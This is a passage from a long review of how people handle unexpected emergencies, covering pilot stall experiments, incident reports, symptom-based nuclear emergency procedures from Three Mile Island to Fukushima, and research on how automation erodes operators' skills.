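| Action | Pilots who did it when expecting the stall | Pilots who did it when surprised |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off the automatic throttle before using the flight controls | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Push the nose down before making strong efforts to level the wings | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
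| Respond promptly to the stall warning and avoid setting it off again | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Use the trim to help hold the nose down | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

On average, pilots completed 2.3 of the four actions when they expected the stall and 1.0 when they did not. No pilot completed more actions in the surprise stall than in the expected one. One pilot who had done everything correctly in the expected stall did not push the nose fully down in the surprise stall until about six seconds after the tailwind began, and he turned the controls hard against the roll at the same moment.

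These were failures to follow a procedure, but every pilot recovered, none came near the aircraft's safety limits, and on average they lost only about 185 feet more height when surprised. The scoring was strict, since a pilot who switched off the automatic throttle one second too late got the same mark as one who never touched it. The pilots were also far from perfect when they knew what was coming. Landman and colleagues accept that their practice session was too short to make anyone fully proficient, and that pilots drilled more thoroughly might have followed the procedure even when surprised.

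Distraction probably explains some of the difference. Pilots took 4.1 seconds to respond when they were looking at a sickness scale and 2.0 seconds when they were waiting for the stall. In this simulator one wing dropped if the pilot did not stop the stall, so a pilot who looked up late was likely to see the aircraft already rolling. Levelling the wings at once is then an understandable mistake, and the largest drop in the table is for that action. The researchers warn that the distraction affected measures such as response time and loss of height. It may also have affected the four scores, although pilots told the researchers that the interruption was typical of real flying.

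Some other features of the simulation matter less because each pilot's two stalls were compared with each other. Only five of the 20 pilots mainly flew the Boeing 737, on which the cockpit was based, and all 20 flew without a co-pilot, but these conditions were the same in both stalls. A co-pilot might still have reduced the effect of surprise by noticing the falling speed while the pilot looked away.

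Landman and colleagues wanted pilots with similar experience, so they excluded simulator instructors and anyone who had flown gliders, aerobatics or military aircraft. These groups have met the widest variety of stalls and unusual attitudes, and Hatano and Inagaki thought such variety would produce adaptive experts. The experiment therefore can't show whether varied flying protects people from surprise.

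### How people replace a mistaken picture

Landman and colleagues explain the results in terms of frames, mental structures that group related knowledge and procedures. A person interprets new information through whichever frame is active. A pilot in the "illusions" part of the session expects odd sensations during a climb and has no reason to think about stalls. When the stall warning goes off, it does not fit the active frame, and the researchers call this mismatch surprise.

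The pilot then has to find a frame that does fit. This may take conscious reasoning at what Rasmussen called the knowledge level, even though the response itself is an ordinary rule. Until the pilot finds that frame, the drilled procedure is hard to recall. A pilot who expects a stall already has the right frame and only has to act. One pilot said afterwards that he had held a different "mental image" of the task and "had to switch".

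During the switch, a pilot may stay confused, lose track of the situation, or settle on a new frame that is also mistaken. In the last case, the pilot may execute a drilled response perfectly and make matters worse. The chess players showed a similar fixation, but they had time to look for a better move and no alarm to signal that their first idea was wrong.

A surprising failure at least shows people that they have misunderstood the situation. An operator who believes that a delivery to a storage tank has finished will take a steady gauge reading as confirmation. If the gauge has stuck and the delivery is still running, the reading will give the operator no reason to reconsider. The stall in the Dutch simulator was easy to notice, so the experiment provides little evidence about failures that seem to confirm a mistaken belief.

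The theory also distinguishes unexpected events from unfamiliar ones. *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events* (Hancock, Cruit and colleagues, 2022), a review for the FAA, cites the agency's definition of unexpected events as those that surprise a pilot by violating expectations. By that definition, a failure that every pilot has rehearsed can still be unexpected when it happens, while a novel failure may not surprise a crew that has watched a system deteriorate for an hour.

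### Why experience may not help with untypical cases

Clewley and Nixon looked to laboratory research on categories to explain why pilots with thousands of flying hours find a variation on a known emergency so hard to identify. People recognise a robin as a bird faster than they recognise a penguin, because a robin is more typical. If knowledge of emergencies works the same way, pilots will recognise a typical example quickly and an untypical one slowly, however often they have seen the typical one.

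At a European short-haul airline, 118 pilots read short descriptions of events and rated how typical each was on a scale from 1 to 9. Seventy of them rated unstable approaches, in which an aircraft coming in to land is outside the safety limits. Approaching too fast scored 5.8, descending too steeply 4.9, and having the engines at idle 4.7. The other 48 rated fuel problems, and these scores differed much more from one event to another. A small imbalance between the tanks scored 6.5, a gradual drop in the amount of fuel predicted to remain on landing scored 4.5, and a fuel leak scored only 1.9.

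Clewley and Nixon also asked where pilots had mainly learned about each kind of event. For fuel problems, 46% named the simulator and 6% everyday flying. For unstable approaches, 18% named the simulator and 59% everyday flying. A simulator exercise may be a brief and simplified example of a fault. Everyday flying mostly repeats the same few patterns, so a pilot may land safely thousands of times without seeing the combination of height, speed and thrust that should make a crew abandon the landing.

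Pilots rated some dangerous events as untypical, but the study did not test whether they would miss those events in a cockpit. A fuel leak may score low only because leaks are rare, and a pilot might still spot a large one immediately. The inference from low ratings to slow recognition relies on experiments with everyday categories such as birds. Real flights give it some support. Investigators of the Air France 447 crash examined 13 other crews with similar airspeed faults, and at least nine had misdiagnosed the fault or not diagnosed it.

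If Clewley and Nixon are right, more repetitions of the standard exercise would do little to prepare pilots for untypical cases, and might even make those cases harder to recognize by reinforcing the typical example. They recommend teaching pilots explicitly about the range of forms an event can take. For a runbook, this would mean describing several ways a fault may first appear, as well as the alert that usually goes with it.

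### Incident reports

In records of actual flights, emergencies that fit the training differ sharply from those that do not. For *Emergency and abnormal situations*, Burian and Barshi (2003) searched a US database of safety incidents reported voluntarily by aviation workers. They found slightly more than 250 reports from January 1999 to July 2000, and 107 of these described the kinds of emergencies or abnormal situations they wanted. Only 22 of the 107 were "textbook" cases, which generally involved one malfunction, had a well-written checklist and featured heavily in simulator training.

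Burian, Barshi and Dismukes (2005) report in *The Challenge of Aviation Emergency and Abnormal Situations* that crews and others handled 19 of the 22 textbook emergencies well (86%), compared with 6 of the 85 other emergencies (7%). One pilot who shut down an engine for the first time in 20 years wrote that it felt as if he "had done it a thousand times before".

These percentages can't be read as success rates for pilots. Nobody verified the reports. Reporting is voluntary, so the number of similar emergencies that went unreported is unknown, and pilots may be more inclined to write when something has gone wrong. The two categories also overlap by definition. An emergency counted as "textbook" partly because it had a good checklist, and handling counted as good partly because the procedures were well written and easy to use. Emergencies with several malfunctions would also be harder than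 those with one, whatever the pilot's training.

Many of the problems were in the checklists rather than in the pilots' thinking. One crew found no checklist for landing gear that would not retract. Another lost hydraulic pressure on the ground and used a checklist written for flight, and the aircraft ran off the end of the taxiway. In a third report, following the smoke checklist on the ground switched off a fan that cooled the electronics. Recognizing the problem better would not have given the first crew a checklist, though knowing what the fan did might have helped in the third case.

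Other reports are closer to what the simulator studies found. One pilot went through the procedure for a failed landing gear extension six times in a row. Some crews finished a checklist and then treated the flight as normal again, although the failed system still affected where and how they could land. Burian and Barshi describe this as thinking about the system instead of the situation. The crews had completed the right procedure, but they thought about the problem only in terms of that procedure.

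Training rarely prepares crews for unfamiliar emergencies. Burian and colleagues note that because simulator time is short, instructors often present one malfunction after another and reset the simulator before a crew has dealt with the consequences. The checklists in these sessions usually work, so an engine fire goes out and its warning light turns off. A crew can pass for years without having to decide what to do when a correct procedure has no effect.

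Drilled responses can still work in an emergency that nobody rehearsed. When part of the fuselage tore off a Boeing 737 in 1988, the crew landed 13 minutes later and estimated that they had completed all or much of 17 checklists, largely from memory. Although the event was extraordinary, many of the actions it required were familiar. Routine expertise allows this kind of transfer, and it worked here because the crew could see which of their routines applied.

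### What pilots report doing

Researchers have also studied what pilots do when no routine applies. *Unraveling the Unexpected* (*Human Factors*, May 2026) examines which events pilots find most unexpected, what strategies they use and how to improve their training. For *Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures* (2022), Cruit, Kochan and colleagues covered the same subjects in hour-long interviews with 50 US airline pilots, who had flown for 25 years on average.

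The pilots most often said they had been surprised by failures of aircraft systems, such as engines or hydraulics, followed by bad weather and the behaviour of crew or passengers. These system failures are among those that airlines train for most, which suggests that an event can be unexpected without being novel.

Pilots said that when a procedure was missing, incomplete or wrong, they adapted one they knew, drew on their knowledge of the aircraft's systems, or looked for a similar event in their past. One pilot traced smoke to an electrical fire because they had experienced one before. Adapting a known procedure and reasoning from how the system works are both on Hatano and Inagaki's list of what adaptive experts do, so pilots at least believe they use structural understanding. The pilot who traced the smoke, however, recognized the problem from experience and did not need to understand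 how the system works.

The pilots generally told interviewers that they handled unexpected events well. On questionnaires, they rated their own mental flexibility at an average of 4.4 out of 5, with little variation. Casner's pilots might have said the same before their simulator session. Cruit and colleagues point out that they collected opinions and did not measure performance. The interviews are therefore useful for learning what experienced people try, but they provide little reliable evidence of how often it works.

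### Stress or shallow knowledge?

A rival explanation for all of these findings is that pilots may understand an emergency well enough and still fail because fear has temporarily impaired their thinking. Martin, Murray and Bates (2013), in *Pathological Reactions*, connect ineffective responses in several accidents with severe startle, freezing and denial. Startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden or threatening, such as a bang. Startle and surprise can each occur without the other. For example, a reading that slowly drifts to a value that makes no sense can surprise pilots without startling them.

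Stress affects the abilities that recognition depends on. Burian and colleagues summarise research showing that it narrows attention to the most obvious or threatening cue and reduces how much a person can hold in mind. It impairs well-practised movements much less. A frightened pilot may therefore fly the aircraft smoothly but fail to put together three readings that would identify the fault. *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) reports that pilots who were more severely startled by an event in a simulator became slower at a listening task they were doing at the same time.

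The Dutch stall experiment offers the best chance to separate the two explanations, because the researchers measured stress. On a scale from 0 to 10, pilots rated their surprise at an average of 1.4 in the expected stall and 8.4 in the surprise stall, while anxiety rose only from 3.3 to 4.1, which was not statistically significant. Heart rate went up by about 14 beats a minute in both stalls. Performance still fell sharply in the surprise stall, which suggests that misunderstanding the situation can disrupt a drilled response without much extra fear. But pilots also reported being more startled in that stall, and their skin conductance, another sign of arousal, rose more. With 20 pilots, and usable heart data from only 15, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of stress.

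Stress probably plays a smaller role in simulators than in real emergencies, because pilots know they are safe. Surprise may also play a smaller role, because they expect something to go wrong. A simulator can also give pilots a false idea of the emergency. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* describes a standard model of the Boeing 737 as perfectly symmetrical, mostly pitching and hardly rolling in a level stall. A pilot trained only on that model might not recognise a stall that began with a dropping wing.

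The remedy depends on the explanation. If stress is the main problem, pilots need ways to steady themselves, such as "winding the clock", which is what Cruit and colleagues' interviewees called slowing down to think before acting. That suits an odd smell at cruising altitude better than a stall, where the pilot has to lower the nose within seconds. If the problem is recognition, pilots need practice with emergencies that vary in form and come at unpredictable times, which Landman and colleagues went on to test in 2018.

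Neither remedy teaches people how the system works, and neither simulator experiment compared pilots who understood stalls well with pilots who understood them poorly. This understanding could plausibly help, because someone who knows that a wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle, whatever the aircraft's speed or attitude, knows what all stalls have in common. All of Landman and colleagues' pilots had heard a briefing on aerodynamics shortly before the test, and it did not protect them from the surprise. But the briefing lasted only twenty minutes, so this is a weak test of whether understanding helps, and some of the pilots might have done worse without it.

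## Can emergency procedures cover failures their authors did not foresee?

The pilots in the simulator experiments knew the right responses but often failed to recognise which emergency they were in. Nuclear engineers faced the same problem after an accident in 1979, and tried to solve it by writing procedures that work even if the crew never finds out what has gone wrong. This approach is the strongest case for procedures because it challenges the assumption that they can help only with failures their authors foresaw.

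### Three Mile Island

In the type of reactor at Three Mile Island, pumps push water through the core, where it picks up heat. The water then flows through steam generators, where it heats a separate supply of water called feedwater. High pressure keeps the water in the core from boiling. The pressuriser, a tank with water at the bottom and steam at the top, controls that pressure and has a relief valve.

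On 28 March 1979 the plant's feedwater pumps stopped. The reactor shut down and the relief valve opened, as designed, but the valve then stuck open. A light on the control panel went out because the electrical signal holding the valve open had stopped, but the crew took this to mean that the valve had closed.

Water escaped from the reactor for more than two hours. Because the leak was at the top of the pressuriser, the pressure fell while the water level in the pressuriser rose. The crew worried about overfilling it and cut back the emergency pumps that were replacing the lost water. Part of the core melted. The President's Commission that investigated the accident concluded that mechanical faults started it and human errors made it much worse.

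The plant's emergency procedures were event-based, meaning the crew had to diagnose the fault before choosing a procedure. An analysis by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) lists separate procedures for a reactor shutdown, a failure of the pressuriser system and a loss of reactor coolant. A stuck relief valve is both a pressuriser failure and a loss of coolant. But the operators expected a loss of coolant to lower the level in the pressuriser. Because the level was rising, they did not think they were losing coolant, so the procedure for that fault could not help them.

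Lochbaum (2016) points out in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants* that event-based procedures also gave little help if the equipment they called for was broken or unavailable, even when the crew had the right diagnosis.

### How symptom-based procedures work

Frederick, one of the operators on duty that morning, later said that no operator should ever face a situation an engineer had not analysed in advance. The industry could not analyse every situation, so it tried to make procedures depend less on knowing the cause. The first revision of Westinghouse's new emergency guidelines dates from 1983, according to the reactor maker's *procedures development and maintenance*. The guidelines are symptom-based, so a crew chooses a procedure by the observed state of the plant. Diagnosis, as the guidelines define it, "does not require identification of the cause" (quoted in Massaiu,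 2016, *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies*).

The method relies on the fact that a reactor can fail in countless ways but has only a few safety functions that the crew must maintain.

| Safety function | Measurements that show a threat | Ways to restore the function |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the reaction | The reactor still produces power after it should have shut down. | Insert the control rods by another means, or add boron, which absorbs neutrons. |
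| Core cooling | The core is too hot, or the water around it too low. | Pump in water, and lower the pressure so that weaker pumps can help. |
| Heat removal | The steam generators have too little water and too little feedwater is flowing in. | Find another supply of feedwater, or remove the heat some other way. |
| Containment | Pressure or radiation rises inside the sealed building around the reactor. | Close any openings, and spray water to condense the steam. |

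The other two functions on Westinghouse's full list are protecting the reactor vessel from cracking and keeping the right amount of water in the cooling system.

After a shutdown, the crew works through an entry procedure that leads to a recovery procedure if the symptoms fit a known event. Meanwhile, one crew member, usually the shift technical advisor, keeps checking the safety functions using status trees. Each tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions about measurements that ends in a colour, from green for a healthy function to red for one in serious danger. A red or orange result takes priority over the recovery procedure. The crew deals with red functions before orange ones, and if two functions have the same colour, it starts with the one higher on the list of safety functions.

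Suppose a faulty software update closes every feedwater valve in a plant, which nobody had thought possible. The reactor shuts down and the steam generators start to dry out. The first question in the tree for heat removal is whether the steam generators have enough water, and the second is whether enough feedwater is flowing. Both answers are no, so the result is red. No other problem ranks higher, because the reaction has stopped and the core is still cool, so the crew opens the procedure for lost heat removal.

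The crew tries the auxiliary feedwater pumps and then the main ones. If neither works, the crew lowers the pressure in the steam generators so that a third, weaker set of pumps can push water in. If that fails too, the crew opens the pressuriser's relief valve to let out hot water and steam, and pumps cold water into the reactor. Operators call this "bleed and feed". It spills radioactive water inside the containment, but it cools the core without any feedwater. The crew can follow all of these steps without knowing about the software update.

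A few responses can cover many faults because different faults threaten the same function, a kind of exception that Ashby allowed for in his law. The people who wrote the procedures still had to foresee that the plant would need each function, that the instruments would measure it correctly, and that at least one way of restoring it would survive. Like whoever wrote the storage tank's runbook, they also needed the structural understanding that the crew could partly do without.

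### A leak that the procedures did not lead to

Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, tested what happens when such procedures do not quite fit. They filmed up to 11 crews from each of two plants in simulators and analysed 38 runs. They designed two emergencies, each adapted separately for the two plants, that would require crews to work some things out for themselves.

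In the first emergency, high-pressure water from the reactor leaked into a low-pressure cooling system, part of which lies outside the containment. Some of the water drained through a relief valve into a tank inside the containment, and the tank burst. The first radiation alarms therefore came from inside the containment, and the procedures led crews to treat the event as an ordinary leak there.

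At the first plant, the procedure for ordinary leaks included a step to identify and isolate the leak, but no instructions for doing so. All 11 crews got out drawings of the plant's pipes. Eight found an explanation that accounted for all the symptoms, two concluded there were two separate leaks, and one only suspected a problem in the low-pressure system. Six crews had missed an early alarm from that system, and four of them did not identify the problem until an instructor, playing a worker elsewhere in the plant, phoned with a report or a strong hint. In a real plant, early detection could give a crew time to stop the leak before the low-pressure pipe burst.

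Five of the 11 crews started with an implausible explanation. Three of them later corrected it, and each time the better explanation came from someone other than the crew member who had proposed the first.

The second plant's procedures included a route from the one for ordinary leaks to one for this kind of leak, but eight of the nine crews analysed could not get there by following the steps. The step that led there was a check for radiation in a neighbouring building. Six crews reached that step before any radiation had reached the building, and the rules gave them no reason to go back and check again. The other two took a route that bypassed the check.

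All nine crews nevertheless found the problem in the low-pressure system. Five first realised that this was no ordinary leak when they saw less steam and pressure in the containment than they expected, given how fast the reactor was losing water. No alarm goes off for missing steam, so these operators had to use a mental model to predict what an ordinary leak would do.

One crew got caught in a loop between two procedures. With all the pumps running, the pressure rose slightly, so the first procedure sent the crew to the second, in which they turned most of the pumps off. The pressure then fell, which sent them back to the first procedure to turn the pumps on again. The shift technical advisor recognised the pattern and suggested leaving the pumps off on the next pass so that the crew could get to the procedure for cooling the plant down. An expert later told the researchers about a better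 way out, but it also departed from the written instructions.

### A leaking valve that seemed to be closed

The second emergency was a loss of feedwater, with an extra fault much like the one at Three Mile Island. One step required the crew to open and close the pressuriser's relief valve. The valve then leaked, although the control panel showed it as closed, and the procedures gave no guidance on finding the leak. At the first plant, five of the eight crews analysed worked out that steam was escaping from the pressuriser. Four of them closed a backup valve to stop it. The fifth decided against this in case the backup valve would not reopen.

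These crews also had to decide whether to start the emergency pumps that inject water into the reactor. Following an earlier step, they had blocked the pumps' automatic start. A printed caution said that they might have to start injection by hand "if conditions degrade", and the procedure left that decision to them. Injection would make up for the leak but could delay the recovery of feedwater. Only one crew decided to start it. Afterwards, six of the eight said they had believed they couldn't act until some measurement crossed a written limit.

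At the second plant, crews restored feedwater by an unusual route. The instructions then sent them back to the procedure they had been using, and some of its steps would have cut off the new supply. Most crews saw this and skipped those steps. This kind of conflict was foreseen when the procedures were written, and their background document says that operators must use judgement.

Roth and colleagues found that in every version of the two emergencies, at least one crew had trouble identifying the problem and responding to it. Their study is good evidence that symptom-based procedures have gaps and that operators who understand the plant can often fill them, but it doesn't show that the procedures would have failed to protect the core. In the feedwater emergency, the core-cooling function turns red when the water level in the reactor vessel falls below 40%, and the researchers ended the runs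 well before that. The crews who waited for a written limit might have responded slowly and still protected the core. No crew worked without procedures, so the study can't show whether crews would have done better with more freedom.

Some of the gaps were fixable. The first plant's procedures had lacked a link to the leak procedure, but newer guidelines included one by the time the study came out.

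### Strict and flexible crews at Halden

Later experiments at the Halden simulator laboratory in Norway tested how closely crews followed procedures that fitted the situation badly. Massaiu reviews three of them, two of which he ran with Holmgren.

The first study, with 14 Swedish crews, included an emergency based on a 1993 event at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. A steam generator tube had ruptured there, but the radiation monitors were not in alarm either time the crew reached the step that checked them. The crew still realised what had happened and moved to a procedure for restoring a safety function, which dealt with the loss of coolant and gave them another chance to diagnose the rupture. In the simulator, nine of the 14 crews also departed from the written steps to reach the right procedure. In most cases these crews succeeded, while those that followed the text to the letter failed,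 usually because they took too long.

Some people attributed this to Sweden's relaxed attitude to procedures, so Massaiu and Holmgren tested five crews from three plants in the US, where the rules are stricter. The US crews also made their own decisions, some far more than others. In one emergency, the two strictest crews relied on emergency injection to cool the reactor for 118 and 137 minutes, compared with 57 to 96 for the others. Both also cooled the reactor too far, which endangered its vessel. Following the procedures closely did not make crews consistently faster at the main tasks.

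The researchers had chosen situations in which literal compliance would cause problems, so this isn't a fair test of strictness in general. Five crews is also a small number. Massaiu notes that less proficient crews tend to follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them, so their difficulties may have partly caused their strictness.

Andersen, Kozin and Maier (2018), in *Biased Decision Making in Realistic Extra-Procedural Nuclear Control Room Scenarios*, re-examined the recordings of the US crews. In one emergency, two steam generators leaked, and the effects of the larger leak hid the smaller one. Only two of the five crews found both leaks, and one of these did so only after a simulated field worker phoned with the information. All five crews first tried to get samples tested, but four stopped trying after opening the emergency procedures. Andersen and colleagues suggest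 that procedures that do not require a diagnosis may discourage crews from looking for one.

This is some of the best evidence from real operators that procedures can do harm, but it is only suggestive. A crew with a plant to stabilise has good reason to stop waiting for samples, and nobody tested the same crews without procedures. The crew that handled the two leaks best averaged 4.7 out of 5 on them, but scored only 2.5 in the other emergency that Andersen and colleagues analysed. It did well at finding one of the leaks there but scored 1 out of 5 for cooling the plant. It had been repeating one procedure while working through another, and may have taken on too much. The trainees in the Hull experiment who understood the spacecraft cabin had a similar problem.

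In the third Halden study, Massaiu and Holmgren counted every intentional action by six Swedish crews that the current step did not call for. About 60% of these actions had good consequences for the plant. The count doesn't measure how much good or harm each action did, so one serious mistake could outweigh several small improvements. Crews that improvised more often did not perform better overall, but the better crews succeeded more often when they improvised. The researchers traced the bad decisions to weak engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how the plant behaves in accidents. Giving crews more freedom would therefore probably not help much unless they also understood the plant better.

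The gaps tend to appear late in an emergency, when the guidance is less detailed, whereas simulator training usually covers about the first hour. In a separate analysis, *Naturalistic decision making in process control* (Massaiu, 2018) examined 74 decisions by four crews that had struggled with a ruptured tube. Nearly all their moves to a wrong procedure happened when the written guidance was loose and the crew had been unable to look beyond it to the plant as a whole.

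### False readings and conflicting goals

A symptom-based procedure depends on accurate measurements. If a gauge wrongly shows that the steam generators are full, the tree for heat removal ends in green while the core loses its cooling. Designers reduce this risk by using several kinds of measurement, since temperature readings will eventually rise if the core is losing its cooling. But the crew may lose time it needs before then, and one fault, such as a power failure, can disable many instruments at once.

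The order of priority settles some conflicts between goals. For example, core cooling ranks above containment, so a crew will spill radioactive water into the containment to save the core. But the order helps only after the measurements have crossed a limit. Before that, crews may have to weigh one function against another, as they did when deciding whether to start emergency injection.

### When shutdown is not a safe state

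Shutdown protects against novel failures only if it leaves the system in a safe state. An operator can take a faulty website offline. A nuclear reactor can shut down in seconds, but its core keeps producing heat.

A reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power still produces about 0.5% of that, or 15 megawatts, a day after shutdown. Heating a kilogram of cold water and boiling it away takes about 2.6 megajoules, so 15 megawatts boils off about 21 tonnes of water an hour. The reactor stays safe after shutdown only as long as operators have working equipment to keep replacing that water or to remove the heat in another way.

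On 11 March 2011, an earthquake struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the three reactors that were running shut down as designed. The earthquake also cut off the outside power supply, and a tsunami then flooded the diesel generators that had taken over. In Units 1 and 2, the flood also disabled the batteries, so the operators in their shared control room lost the lights and nearly all the instruments. Without those instruments, they could not use the plant's symptoms to choose a procedure.

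Workers took batteries from cars to power some gauges. That evening, the gauge in Unit 1 showed water above the fuel, although later analyses indicate that the water had already fallen below it. Fire engines could pump in more water only if the pressure in the reactor came down. To relieve the pressure in the containment, workers had to release radioactive gas, and without power, they had to enter areas of high radiation to open a valve by hand. The cores of all three reactors melted.

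The procedures for restoring safety functions would still have described the right goals, since the cores needed water and the containments needed protection. The operators lacked a working means of achieving them. Understanding the plant helped them look for other methods, such as using fire engines, but it couldn't restore the electricity.

### Guidance for severe accidents

Once the core is badly damaged, separate severe accident guidelines replace the emergency procedures. Their purpose is to limit the release of radioactive material and remove the remaining heat. These guidelines existed before Fukushima, and Lochbaum describes them as part of the industry's response to Three Mile Island. Under them, a team of engineers outside the control room typically makes more of the decisions, weighing the likely benefits of an action, such as flooding the reactor, against the damage it might do.

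After Fukushima, US regulators ordered plants to prepare for a long loss of power from any cause. Plants bought portable pumps and generators and added connections for them in more than one place. This applies the logic of symptom-based procedures to equipment, because a portable pump can cool a core whether a flood, a fire or something nobody has thought of disabled the permanent ones.

The industry also revised its severe accident guidelines. Massaiu cites Vayssier's criticism that the new version contains detailed instructions that depend entirely on plant measurements and not on what is known about the damage. Instruments are most likely to fail in severe accidents, and few people have ever seen how a melting core behaves. Engineers with only unreliable readings would have to estimate the reactor's state from what they knew of its design and the accident so far, then choose an action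 that would do little harm if they were wrong.

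## Does working beside automation erode the knowledge needed to take over?

Engineers who face a melting core with unreliable gauges have to rely on what they already know about the reactor. Operators in milder novel failures also have to rely on what they know once they have no written steps left to follow. But people who supervise automated systems spend most of their time watching equipment run normally, and they may gradually lose the knowledge they would need in a failure.

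### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) describes designers who regard operators as unreliable and automate as much of the job as they can. Operators keep the tasks the designers did not know how to automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Taking over is harder than ordinary manual control because something has probably gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions. Operators therefore need to be more skilled than average when they take over, but the automation has removed the everyday work that used to build and maintain that skill.

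Operators can lose the skill of controlling a process by hand. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing above and below the target. Timing and the sense of how far to turn a control get worse with disuse, so an experienced operator who has only watched for years may perform like a beginner. When the readings start to swing, this operator can't easily tell whether the cause is a fault in the plant or their own clumsy handling.

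Operators can also lose track of the system's current state. Bainbridge observed that people who control a process by hand remember their predictions and decisions about it more than the raw readings. This knowledge takes time to build, so manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process. An operator suddenly called in by an alarm has to make decisions without that preparation.

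The third loss is structural understanding. Bainbridge argued that operators can devise new strategies for unusual situations only if they know the process well. People recall knowledge more easily when they use it often, and they develop this kind only by using it and seeing whether it works. She expected operators who took a classroom course without practical exercises to understand little of it and remember less.

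The problem may not show in the first operators of an automated plant, because many of them used to run the process by hand. Bainbridge worried that automated systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. She noted that frequent alarms give operators plenty of practice. By her argument, operators should therefore lose the most skill where automation fails least often, and she concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

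### How automation can hide a fault

Automation can reduce people's practice at fixing faults and also make faults harder to notice. Bainbridge pointed out that an automatic controller may compensate for a failure so well that no trend appears until the process is beyond control.

Suppose an automatic controller keeps a storage tank at 500 litres by adjusting its inlet valve, which can let in at most 12 litres a minute. Eight litres a minute flow out to customers. A leak starts and grows by one litre a minute every hour. The controller opens the valve further to compensate, so the gauge stays at 500. After four hours the valve is fully open (8 + 4 = 12) and the level begins to fall. The operator, who has seen a steady reading all shift, takes over a tank with a large leak and no spare inflow.

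An operator setting the valve by hand would have noticed that they kept having to open it. A runbook could restore some of this information by including a step to record the valve's position every hour. But Bainbridge warned that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

### Which flying skills do airline pilots keep?

Airliners are a good test of the argument because their automation is very reliable and their pilots learned to fly without it. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown nearly 18,000 hours on average, in a simulator. A co-pilot working with the researchers carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

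The pilots' hand skills were mostly intact. On arrival at the airport, they missed 15% of speed assignments and 10% of altitude assignments when flying by hand from the basic instruments, compared with 8% and 2% on autopilot, but the differences were not statistically significant. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised flying with neither the autopilot nor the display that tells pilots how to move the controls. But when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, pilots in one of the hand-flying conditions missed 12 of 32 speed assignments.

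Pilots had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves from one step of the route to the next. They remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next. Fifteen of the 16 could still tune the older radio equipment correctly, but four failed to set the course for the final approach, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading after abandoning the landing. Only one pilot completed the whole exercise without an error of this kind.

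Casner and colleagues also switched off the warnings that identify instrument failures and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Pilots who said something was wrong | Pilots who checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed it | What happened to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% strayed from the assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator was wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% strayed from the assigned heading |
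| Every airspeed reading was wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed each fault, but many did not deal with it in time. In the airspeed failure, half set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times. Pilots who said their airline's refresher training included puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures.

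This study can't show that automation caused the weaknesses, because the researchers tested each pilot once and had no comparison group of pilots who had always flown without automation. Some of these pilots may never have been good at diagnosing instruments. The best evidence of a decline is a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which Casner's team took as its model. Mengelkoch's pilots trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months. They could still control the aircraft well, but they got much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of position and recognising abnormal situations.

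Casner and colleagues have a plausible account of how the same thing could happen to people who never stop flying. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots what they were thinking about. Pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on full autopilot and 7% of the time when flying by hand from basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings in the airspeed failure (0.76). Pilots who actively follow what the computer is doing may keep their skills without touching the controls. But weaker pilots may simply daydream more, and 16 people are too few to separate the two explanations.

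All 16 pilots had trained thoroughly early in their careers to fly from basic instruments, so they belong to Bainbridge's first generation. Casner and colleagues caution that their reassuring result about hand skills may not hold for pilots who get less of that training.

### Taking over after automated decisions

Operators who keep their skills can make little use of them if they don't know what the system is doing. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), Endsley and Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that makes decisions from stored rules. When the program failed, people who understood the situation less well took longer to decide. Their understanding depended partly on how much control they had kept while the program was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the main reason for poorer understanding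 was a shift from active to passive processing, since someone who only receives a decision has less need to work out what led to it.

Later experiments gave mixed results. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) compared several ways of dividing a control task between a person and a computer. People with more automation performed better in routine operation and generally understood the situation better, but the level of automation was not consistently related to how well they coped after a breakdown.

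Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 such experiments in a 2014 meta-analysis. They ranked the automated systems within each experiment from least to most automated, then scored how consistently performance rose or fell with the ranking. A score of 1 means performance always improved with more automation, and −1 means it always got worse. The average score was 0.51 for routine work (16 experiments) and −0.34 for doing the task by hand after a complete breakdown (nine experiments). More automation made takeovers worse in five of those nine and had no clear harmful effect in the other four.

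The trade-off was much stronger in experiments that compared automation that only analyses information with automation that also chooses the action, with a takeover score of −0.90. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because people who still have to choose must keep thinking about the situation. But only two experiments seem to have contributed to that score, both by members of the Berlin group that produced the meta-analysis, so the evidence for a boundary between these two kinds of automation is promising but not conclusive.

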